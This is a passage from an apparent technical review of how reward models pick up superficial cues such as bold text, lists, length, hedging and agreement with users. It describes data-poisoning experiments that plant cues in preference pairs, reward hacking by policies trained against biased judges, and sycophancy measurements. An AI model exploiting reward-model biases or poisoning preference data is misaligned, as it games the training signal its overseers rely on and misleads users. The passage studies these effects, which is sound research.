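|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
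| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

The reward model came to favour both cues when they were planted in chosen responses. For lists, about 100 planted pairs raised the win rate by 20 points. Even when 0.70% of the training pairs were planted, a batch of 128 contained less than one on average. An attacker could do the same by adding such pairs to a public dataset, which security researchers study as data poisoning.

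The small percentages are less surprising given the deleted samples. The planted pairs were a tiny share of the dataset but contained practically all of its evidence about the cue, and in those pairs the response with the cue was always the chosen one. The contingency was therefore at its maximum in every row, and only the number of pairings varied. Rescorla's experiments with rats also varied the contingency.

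The two curves have different shapes. The list curve rises steeply and then flattens, as expected if the error shrinks while the cue gains weight. The 100% limit on win rates does not explain this flattening. If the score differences in the test pairs follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 71.5% means that lists have an average advantage of 0.57 standard deviations. The first 100 pairs added 0.54 standard deviations to this advantage, and the next 900 added only 0.26.

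For bold text, the gain instead grew, from 0.22 standard deviations over the first 250 pairs to 0.76 over the next 250. The linear rule can't produce this acceleration because its error shrinks during training. A deep network might, since its internal representation of bold text could strengthen during training and make later pairs more effective. But each row comes from a separately trained model, and Zhang and colleagues give only one figure per row, so the jump may partly reflect variation between training runs.

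It is also odd that the baseline model favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs, since its preference data contained none. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias. It amounts to 115 of 200 pairs, and coin flips would produce a result at least that high about one time in fifty, so the bias is probably real but not certain. It may come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma started with different leanings, which further preference training reduced but did not always remove. If the bias towards bold was inherited in this way, bold was not a fully neutral stimulus before training. Lists, at 51%, were much closer to neutral.

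Zhang and colleagues' table does not show whether models trained only with bold pairs also come to favour lists, or whether those trained only with list pairs come to favour bold. A model that had learned to favour any formatting over plain text would produce the same figures.

### Does bold overshadow lists?

For the model with both cues, Zhang and colleagues used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs. They say bold tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. The reported figures don't show overshadowing, though this description resembles it.

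| Planted pairs | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70% bold | 88.0% | not reported |
| 1.40% lists | not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Lists did as well alongside bold as they did alone. Bold did worse alongside lists, by ten test pairs out of 200, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues give no win rates for the equal mixture.

Overshadowing also requires both cues to occur together and share one error, but each planted pair differed in a single cue. When two responses differ only in bold text, lists cancel out of the linear update, so the cues do not compete directly. The dominance of bold could reflect what each cue does alone, since 0.70% of planted pairs gave bold a win rate of 88% and lists 77.5%. That advantage depends on the amount, because lists were ahead at 0.14% and 0.35%. A test of overshadowing would put both cues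 into the same chosen responses, test each cue separately, and compare the results with models that had received equally many pairs with one cue.

### The same test on existing models

Zhang and colleagues also applied their test to seven existing preference models, including GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Six of them picked the bold version in at least 77.5% of pairs. With ties counted as half a win, the lists' win rate ranged from about 50% to 93.5%.

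The researchers had also counted cues in the training data for two of the models, FsfairX and Zephyr, which allows a rough comparison between contingency and score. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model. Zephyr is a chatbot trained with DPO, so its score is computed from its own probabilities. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

| Model and cue | Share of chosen responses with the cue | Share of rejected responses with the cue | Win rate of the cue |
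|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX, link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| FsfairX, affirmative opening | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Zephyr, exclamation mark | 22.50% | 23.96% | 72% |
| Zephyr, link | 3.17% | 2.32% | 58% |
| Zephyr, affirmative opening | 10.94% | 11.73% | 21% |

In five of the six rows, the model favours the cue if it was more common in chosen responses and disfavours it if it was less common. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's results as consistent with its training data, but its preference for exclamation marks goes against the counts. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planting experiments because nobody controlled what else differed between the chosen and rejected responses.

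### Cues that accompany better answers

In ordinary preference data, a cue usually appears alongside other differences between the responses, and the chosen response is often better. The cue and quality then compete to reduce the same prediction error. Two studies planted cues under these conditions.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, put the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in a collection of 700,000 pairs. Their model, based on Gemma-2-9b, reads both responses together and predicts the winner rather than scoring each one separately. They trained a second model on the same data, extended with responses to other prompts so that the phrase also appeared in rejected responses. To test the models, they generated 8 or 64 responses per prompt, added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of them, and had each model pick the best. A model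 unaffected by the phrase would pick responses containing it about as often as they occurred. The first model picked them more often than the second did. Because the phrase was added at random, better content can't explain the difference.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a cue through the language model that generated the responses. They trained this model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. "AI" appeared only in the chosen response in 41.21% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 0.12%.

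The resulting reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs with otherwise similar content. GPT-4.1, the labeller, preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4% of matched pairs. A reward model can thus learn to favour something that its labeller mildly disfavours. In the training data, when exactly one response contained the keyword, that response won 99.7% of the time, so the model had almost no examples that separated the keyword from quality.

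Hahm and colleagues also mixed pairs of this kind into ordinary preference data. The effect on selected responses emerged when these pairs made up 5% of the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed only 0.14% to shift the win rate of lists. The outcome measures differ, so the thresholds are not directly comparable. But one would expect a higher threshold when quality explains part of each label and the remaining data may also contain the cue in rejected responses.

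A small experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) made the cue and the correct rule equally reliable. The task was to pick the odd one out among five foods, four of which belonged to one category. If the four are always fruits in training, "choose what is not a fruit" works as well as the correct rule. When the categories changed, reward models trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. They had evidently not learned the correct rule, although a score near chance doesn't prove that they had learned the shortcut.

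### From the reward model to the policy

A planted cue matters to users only if it becomes more common in the policy's output. The simplest way this can happen is through best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, without any change to the weights. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained on both cues and found that, as n increased, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

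Training the policy had a larger effect. The starting policy was a version of Llama-3-8B that had learned only from example answers and rarely used bold. The experiment compared ordinary DPO, which labels one fixed batch of the policy's responses, with two online methods that keep scoring new responses as the policy changes: three rounds of iterative DPO, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge and corrects for length.

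| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | Benchmark win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |

After a first round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. Later rounds trained on responses from a policy that already used more formatting, so there was more of it to reward.

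The planted pairs are not responsible for the whole increase. In a separate experiment with ordinary DPO, even the baseline reward model made a policy use more bold and lists. A reference model that other researchers trained by iterative DPO, with a reward model trained on ordinary preference data, used bold in 41.5% of responses. The table has no result for online training against the baseline reward model, so it doesn't show how much the planted pairs added. The benchmark also can't show whether the responses improved, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs with identical content and the plain version in only 1%, with ties in the other 19%.

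Hahm and colleagues saw stronger amplification. The keyword "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% of responses under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% when best-of-n sampling increased from 1 to 16 candidates. However, their policy's responses were better when they contained the keyword, so even a reward model that gave the keyword no weight would select them. They confirmed this with four outside reward models, which all scored matched responses higher without the keyword. Best-of-n sampling with these models still made the keyword more frequent. The spread of a cue through a policy therefore does not prove that the reward model favours it.

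To separate the two causes, they trained reward models on the keyword-laden preference data and used them to train policies that lacked the built-in link between keyword and quality. PPO raised the keyword's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. The reward model alone can therefore pass on a cue, but the effect was much smaller in these runs.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen response with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20%. After PPO against an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of test prompts. Here too, the starting policy may explain part of the result, because it had already learned the phrase from the chosen responses in an earlier training stage. The reward model did contribute, since using one trained to be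 less sensitive to the phrase reduced the figure to 19.78%. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, although the user in their prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true.

A policy can't exploit a cue that it never produces. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained against a judge with planted biases. The policies exploited biases toward certain words and self-praise on both datasets, but not a bias toward tone on one dataset or toward format on the other. The paper suggests that they rarely produced the tone and format cues and would have needed longer training to discover them. Even a rare cue can be reinforced, however, if there are enough responses. Bold appeared in only 0.37% of responses before Zhang and colleagues trained their policy, but with five responses to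 each of 20,000 prompts, that is still about 370 examples to reinforce.

### Varying the cue's reliability

Most of these studies compare planting a cue with planting it less or not at all. They have no group in which the cue is common but uninformative, as the tone was in Rescorla's random-shock group.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of three sizes on datasets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. They used DPO, a related preference method called KTO, and imitation of the chosen responses. In one task, correct answers to questions about a document always contained a date. Raising the share from 10% to 90% changed DPO's average accuracy from 31.1% to 30.2% and imitation's from 39.9% to 42.3%. The largest drop was in imitation's accuracy, from 46.5%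 to 10.8%, when every chosen answer in the affected examples was "no answer".

These results are weak evidence of whether the models learned the cues. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy, and a model that adds a needless date to every answer can still be accurate. They also trained no separate reward model. Their 10% is 14 times the share of planted pairs that gave bold its 88% win rate, so it is not a small amount. If such a cue is just as reliable at 10% as at 90%, the update rule predicts that its weight will reach the same final value in both cases, but at different speeds.

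Hahm and colleagues included an uninformative cue. When responses with and without the keyword were about equally good, and only one response in a pair contained it, that response was slightly more often the rejected one. Best-of-16 sampling did not increase the keyword's frequency. When responses with the keyword were slightly better, its frequency rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. This fits the contingency account, but the change in quality affected both the policy's responses and the reward model's training data, so the result can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

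The study that varies the pairing most systematically comes from outside reward modelling. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to answer factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics problems, which don't. The cue was an instruction in the prompt to put the final answer inside special tags. They varied the share of prompts with this cue that called for search, from 100% down to 50%, where the cue was uninformative. They then gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured how much more often it searched when the cue was present.

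| Prompts with the cue that called for search | Extra searches on advanced problems (percentage points) | Extra searches on grade-school problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The cue had a clear effect at 80% and above and almost none at 70% and below. The reward-model rule predicts no such threshold. A cue that wins 70% of its comparisons should settle at a weight of 0.85, and one that wins 80% at 1.39. Yang and colleagues trained one model per level for only 30 steps, and they leave open whether the threshold holds elsewhere.

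A perfectly reliable cue was not always enough to make the model use a tool, either. When Yang and colleagues paired programming-related cues with the mathematics problems, the model did not start running code on factual questions. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems had barely improved during training, and they suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it uses that tool successfully. In their setting, unlike in reward-model training, the reward depends on what the model does.

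## Which superficial cues do current reward models respond to?

Planting a cue shows what a reward model can learn when a researcher controls the pairing. Ordinary preference data lacks this control, so a cue's effect on the score is harder to interpret. A higher score may accurately reflect people's liking for the cue, or the model may give the cue more weight than people do. If developers filtered the data to remove a known bias, the model may instead have learned to penalise the cue. To tell these cases apart, researchers need human judgments of the same responses, or questions with a known correct answer.

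### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B reward models on three public datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences between dialogue responses. They then generated eight responses to each prompt and correlated the reward models' scores with response length.

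| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Length accounted for about half of the variation in the WebGPT model's scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52), although the labels favoured longer responses only mildly. WebGPT had the weakest contingency of the datasets but the strongest correlation. This is probably because a correlation measures how much of the variation comes from length, not how much a longer answer raises the score. The WebGPT model was only six percentage points more accurate than the rule "pick the longer answer", so it had learned little else that could move its scores.

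A high correlation with length therefore doesn't prove that a model overweights it. Singhal and colleagues found more direct evidence by tracking each pair of responses over several rounds of training. For most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed nearly equal. Where the model was confidently wrong, it nearly always favoured the longer response.

Policies trained against these reward models wrote longer responses, with the average on WebGPT rising from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by comparing responses of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. They also trained policies with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. These policies beat the starting policy in 56% of simulated comparisons on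 WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models.

The language models that judged these comparisons may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy produced even longer text than the formula did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively.

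### Five cues and what people think of them

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data and built on versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used 100 questions for each of five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote the answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one cue, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

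| Cue | How often models favour the version with the cue | Conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| list structure | 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people | about 15% |
| flattery | slightly less often than people | about 41% |
| length | 60.1% of pairs | substantial, but below 50% |
| jargon | much more often than people | over 50% |
| vagueness | much more often than people | over 50% |

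Lists are the clearest example of a cue that people also like. Lists won 65.5% of the time in the training data, and people preferred them even more strongly in the matched pairs, perhaps because nothing else competed for their attention. If people and models had each picked the list in 89.5% of pairs independently of each other, they would have disagreed in only 19%, so the low conflict rate doesn't mean that they agreed about which lists were good.

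The gap between the model's 89.5% and the 65.5% in the training data also doesn't show that the model exaggerates the preference for lists. Even a model with exactly the right bonus for lists would favour the version with the list in 100% of pairs where nothing else differs, because a win rate counts any higher score as a win, however small the difference.

People picked the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 41% of pairs. That is not much better than the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated. Three language models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favoured flattery much more strongly, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

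The reward models overweight two cues, jargon and vagueness. In the training data, people preferred the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but they preferred it less often when jargon was the main difference between two answers. They may have preferred it in the training data because expert answers contain more jargon, in which case the models learned a cue that accompanied quality. Vagueness could have a similar explanation if annotators rewarded breadth, since vague answers touch on many points without being specific about any. But Bharadwaj and colleagues name only lists and jargon as cues with a positive correlation in the training sample, so it is less clear why the models prefer vagueness.

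Averaged over the five cues, the amount of a cue had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices. The model's correlation matters more here because it describes the learned response. It shows that adding these cues tends to raise the score when the content stays roughly the same, so a policy trained against that score will be rewarded for adding them. The human correlation serves as a baseline, because if it had also been +0.36, the model would simply have reflected people's tastes.

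Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The opposite signs of the two correlations are more informative than this ratio, because a reward model applies its preferences more consistently than a group of annotators does. That consistency can by itself strengthen a correlation, but it can't turn a mild dislike into a preference. The averages hide differences between cues, since people clearly favoured lists.

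### Style against correctness

A reward model that overweights style should make more mistakes when the worse response is better formatted. The benchmark RM-Bench tests this with a better and a worse response to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran it on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on the same version of the Skywork data as the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. They averaged the results over five training runs.

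| Type of prompt | Better response has more style | Equal style | Worse response has more style |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| requests the model should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| whole benchmark | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The percentages show how often the better response got the higher score. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every column, the percentages also give a rough comparison of style and correctness. In chat, the difference in style is worth about 0.9 standard deviations and the difference in correctness about 0.6. In mathematics, they are worth about 1.0 and 0.3. People may well like formatting, but no reasonable preference for it would justify choosing the wrong answer to a mathematics problem in almost four out of five cases.

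Style moved the scores for code less than those for chat, by about 0.6 standard deviations. But the model's scores barely separated correct code from incorrect code when the styles were equal, so there was almost nothing to outweigh the formatting. Style made almost no difference to the scores for refusals, which are presumably easy to recognise. A superficial cue therefore does the most damage where the reward model measures quality badly.

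Other reward models have similar trouble. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five on the pairs in which the worse response has more style. The models' accuracy ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. The best was a small model from Skywork's second generation. According to Wang and colleagues, Skywork trained that generation on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million, partly to make it more robust to length and formatting.

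### A reversed length bias

Curation can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three reward models from Skywork's second generation, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. For each grade-school math problem, they prepared a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length, and a verbose correct one (477 words on average). The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

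| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It did well when the correct solution was verbose only because it rewarded verbosity. The four newer models penalised verbosity, and padding a correct solution lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. In many cases they preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one, though they still chose the correct one more often than not.

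Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curated against verbosity. This fits the update rule. If developers select pairs in which the longer response usually loses, the contingency becomes negative and length gets a negative weight. The three Skywork models, which shared a training pipeline but had different base models, all changed in the same direction. The study did not train the same model with and without curation, so the cause remains an inference. Mistakes could also have lowered the verbose solutions' scores, because a language model with 8 billion parameters wrote them.

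The reversal doesn't extend to every kind of text. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, all five models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer ones. Longer answers may have been better there. The figures also pool responses to different prompts, and some prompts may get both longer answers and higher scores. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain score differences between prompts because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

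Correlations within a prompt are more informative because they affect which response is chosen. Fein and colleagues generated 64 candidate responses to each of 512 general prompts. The correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, and 0.08 on mathematics problems. Three years earlier, Singhal and colleagues had found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and policies were different, but the drop is large enough to suggest that length now has much less influence on the choice between typical responses.

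Liu and colleagues took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and selected pairs in which style favoured the response that the user had rejected. A Skywork model gave the user's choice the higher score in only 22.9% of these pairs, and the five models they tested averaged 32.8%. The low agreement is partly due to the selection. If people choose lists 65% of the time, a model with the correct bonus for lists will be wrong in every otherwise equal pair in which the list lost. The result still shows that curation had not made the Skywork model penalise style in general. Reward models from the same family can penalise padding in arithmetic and still reward style in conversation, so a single "length bias" figure per model can be misleading.

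### Hedging

Fein and colleagues next added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four question sets covering arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. A reader might reasonably prefer a correct answer without this phrase, but should still prefer a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points, and the smallest Skywork model lost 30.6 points. On arithmetic, the Skywork model based on Llama ranked the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases.

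If the penalty for hedging reflected the model's own knowledge, it should be weaker on questions the model gets wrong, meaning those where it doesn't rank the correct answer first when no answers are hedged. It was weaker in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but often only slightly. The exception was the same Skywork model on arithmetic, which always preferred the direct version of the correct answer. The largest difference was for AllenAI's model on one set of factual questions, where it preferred the direct version on 84.6% of the questions it got right and 23.5% of those it got wrong. In every other combination, the four newer models still preferred the direct version on more than three quarters of the questions they got wrong.

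Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge these answers, so we can't tell from the results whether the models exaggerate a human preference for confidence or acquired the preference some other way. But the models clearly give confidence too much weight if the aim is to reward correct answers.

A reward model can also learn to favour hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the rank correlation between a reward model's preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after further training on pairs in which the chosen response was more hedged. The chosen responses in that training set were also longer and often contained an exclamation mark, and the chosen responses in the test pairs were more hedged too. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better recognition of the chosen response. Before this training, the model's preferences already correlated with length at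 0.34.

### Answer order, agreement and familiar style

Some of the cues Fein and colleagues found depend on the prompt as well as the response. When a question listed several possible answers, the position of the correct one affected how reliably the reward models recognised it. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. On arithmetic, the gap between the two positions was 37.2 percentage points for DeBERTa and 24.3 for the Skywork model based on Llama. The Skywork model's gap was about three points or less on the other three question sets.

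Answer order is unlikely to be a conditioned stimulus. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so position could have predicted the label in few training pairs. Generative language models have similar biases, and a reward model might instead inherit them from the model it is built on.

Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user by adding a suggested answer to questions the reward model had already answered correctly. Ideally, the model would agree with all of the correct suggestions and none of the incorrect ones.

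| Reward model | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Agrees with an incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |

The DeBERTa model followed the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The newer models took correctness into account, but even the best of them abandoned a correct answer in nearly a quarter of cases. Both papers call the behaviour they measured sycophancy, but Bharadwaj and colleagues measured flattery, which changes an answer's tone and which people liked about half the time. Agreeing with a false suggestion makes the answer itself wrong, whether or not people approve of it.

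The last cue is resemblance to the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was according to one language model, compared with the median of nine others. A response that is unusually probable for one model resembles that model's style. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. This is the least certain of their findings. They did not hold the content constant, so some styles may have scored higher because they accompanied better answers.

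### Scores implicit in a language model

All the reward models above have a separate output for the score. A language model trained with DPO has no such output, but its probabilities define an *implicit* score,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which rises when training has made the response more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked whether such scores rely more on the exact wording of a response than explicit ones do. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss.

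Their explanation starts from a single training step. If training adjusts only the final layer, an explicit model's score for a new response changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\big\rangle$$

where $g$ is the shared error from the Bradley–Terry update and each $h$ is the network's internal representation of a response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response also gains. The implicit score depends on individual tokens as well. Tokens that the new response shares with the chosen one raise its score, but different tokens in similar places can lower it, even if they mean the same thing.

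Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on pairs in which the chosen response agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed, with four fixed wordings for each. Both kinds of model learned to rank these pairs perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

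They then trained on larger datasets, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| general chat | similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| general chat | paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| general chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| mathematics | similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| mathematics | mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
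| mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results strongly support the explanation, because the two kinds of model were equally accurate until the form of the responses changed. The chat results are less clear, because paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, which narrowed the gap between them. Razin and colleagues reply that even the ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses, which would put the implicit models at a disadvantage before any paraphrasing or translation.

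Razin and colleagues did not vary length or the use of lists separately, and an implicit model could be sensitive to particular words yet respond less to bullet points than an explicit one. The implicit models were also not always worse, since after training on chat they were ten points more accurate than the explicit models on mathematics and code. The paper leaves this advantage for future work to explain.

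## How can one measure what a single cue adds to the score?

The claim that a list adds half a point to a response's score is causal. It means that the same response would have scored half a point less without the list, with nothing else changed. No dataset contains the score for that altered response, so the available tests approximate it in different ways. The tests that take the least effort are the easiest to misread.

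### Correlation

The simplest test uses responses that already exist. It takes the average score of the responses with the cue and subtracts the average score of those without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call the result the naive estimate. Suppose that a reward model computes the score $w_q q + w_c c$, where $q$ is the quality of the response and $c$ is 1 if it has the cue and 0 if not. The naive estimate then comes to

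$$w_c + w_q\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid c=1] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid c=0]\big)$$

If the model gives lists no weight and quality a weight of 1, but responses with lists are 0.5 higher in quality on average, the estimated effect of a list is 0.5 instead of 0. Collecting more responses makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Conversely, a model that rewards padding may show no correlation between length and score if padded answers are usually worse.

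Comparing only responses to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts. Controlling statistically for quality removes more of the confounding, but it requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. If that measure is noisy, the cue's estimated effect still includes part of quality's effect. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the confounding on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, by varying how strongly complexity correlated with helpfulness in the sample. The naive estimate of complexity's effect changed with the sample, although the reward model stayed the same.

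### Edited pairs

A stronger test changes the cue and keeps the rest of the response the same. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, and the difference between their scores estimates the effect of the cue. A program can edit some cues, for instance by deleting the asterisks that mark bold text. Cues such as flattery and vagueness are spread across whole sentences, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite those sentences.

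The measured effect of a cue such as lists can depend on whether the edit adds or removes it, since a list may suit a recipe better than a letter of condolence. Removing lists from responses that have them gives the average effect among those responses, which statisticians call the effect on the treated. Adding lists to responses without them gives the average effect among those responses. The effect of adding a cue is often more relevant for predicting what a policy will learn, because a policy that rarely uses lists can gain from them only by adding them.

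Rewriting creates a new problem because language models also make changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues give the example of a film review full of typos, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of" and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite it so that it no longer started with a vowel. The new version began with "Great" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of starting with a vowel.

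### Rewriting twice

Their remedy is to rewrite the review again:

1. Label each response according to whether it has the cue.
2. Ask a language model to switch the cue, adding it where it is absent and removing it where it is present, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to switch the cue back in the rewritten version.
4. Set the original aside. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the cue from the score of the one with it.
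5. Average these differences over all responses.

The second rewrite of the film review started with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The estimated effect for this review is therefore zero, as one would expect.

To see why the errors cancel, split the score into a part $f$, which depends on the cue and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and a part $g$, which depends on the things it may change by accident. For a response that has the cue, comparing the original with one rewrite gives

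$$f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}} + g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{first rewrite}}$$

and comparing the two rewrites gives

$$f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}} + g_{\text{second rewrite}} - g_{\text{first rewrite}}$$

If the rewriter's side effects are the same on average whether it adds or removes the cue, the last two terms of the second expression cancel.

This argument assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit and that the score is a sum of the two parts. The first assumption is probably weaker for length, because a language model that lengthens an answer may add facts as well as words. The second fails if, say, a typo lowers the score more in a formatted answer than in a plain one. Both versions in the final comparison are polished machine prose, so the estimate may not hold for sloppier text.

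Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the true effect. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then estimated the effect of the vowel on FsfairX's scores. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They then applied the method to leading reward models of 2024. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, so they suggested that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their results suggest that correlations exaggerate the bias, but the longer version still won most pairs in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who also used double rewriting.

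### The human baseline

Suppose that a reward model gives the higher score to the version with the cue in 130 of 200 counterfactual pairs. The win rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.65 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.65 \pm 0.066$$

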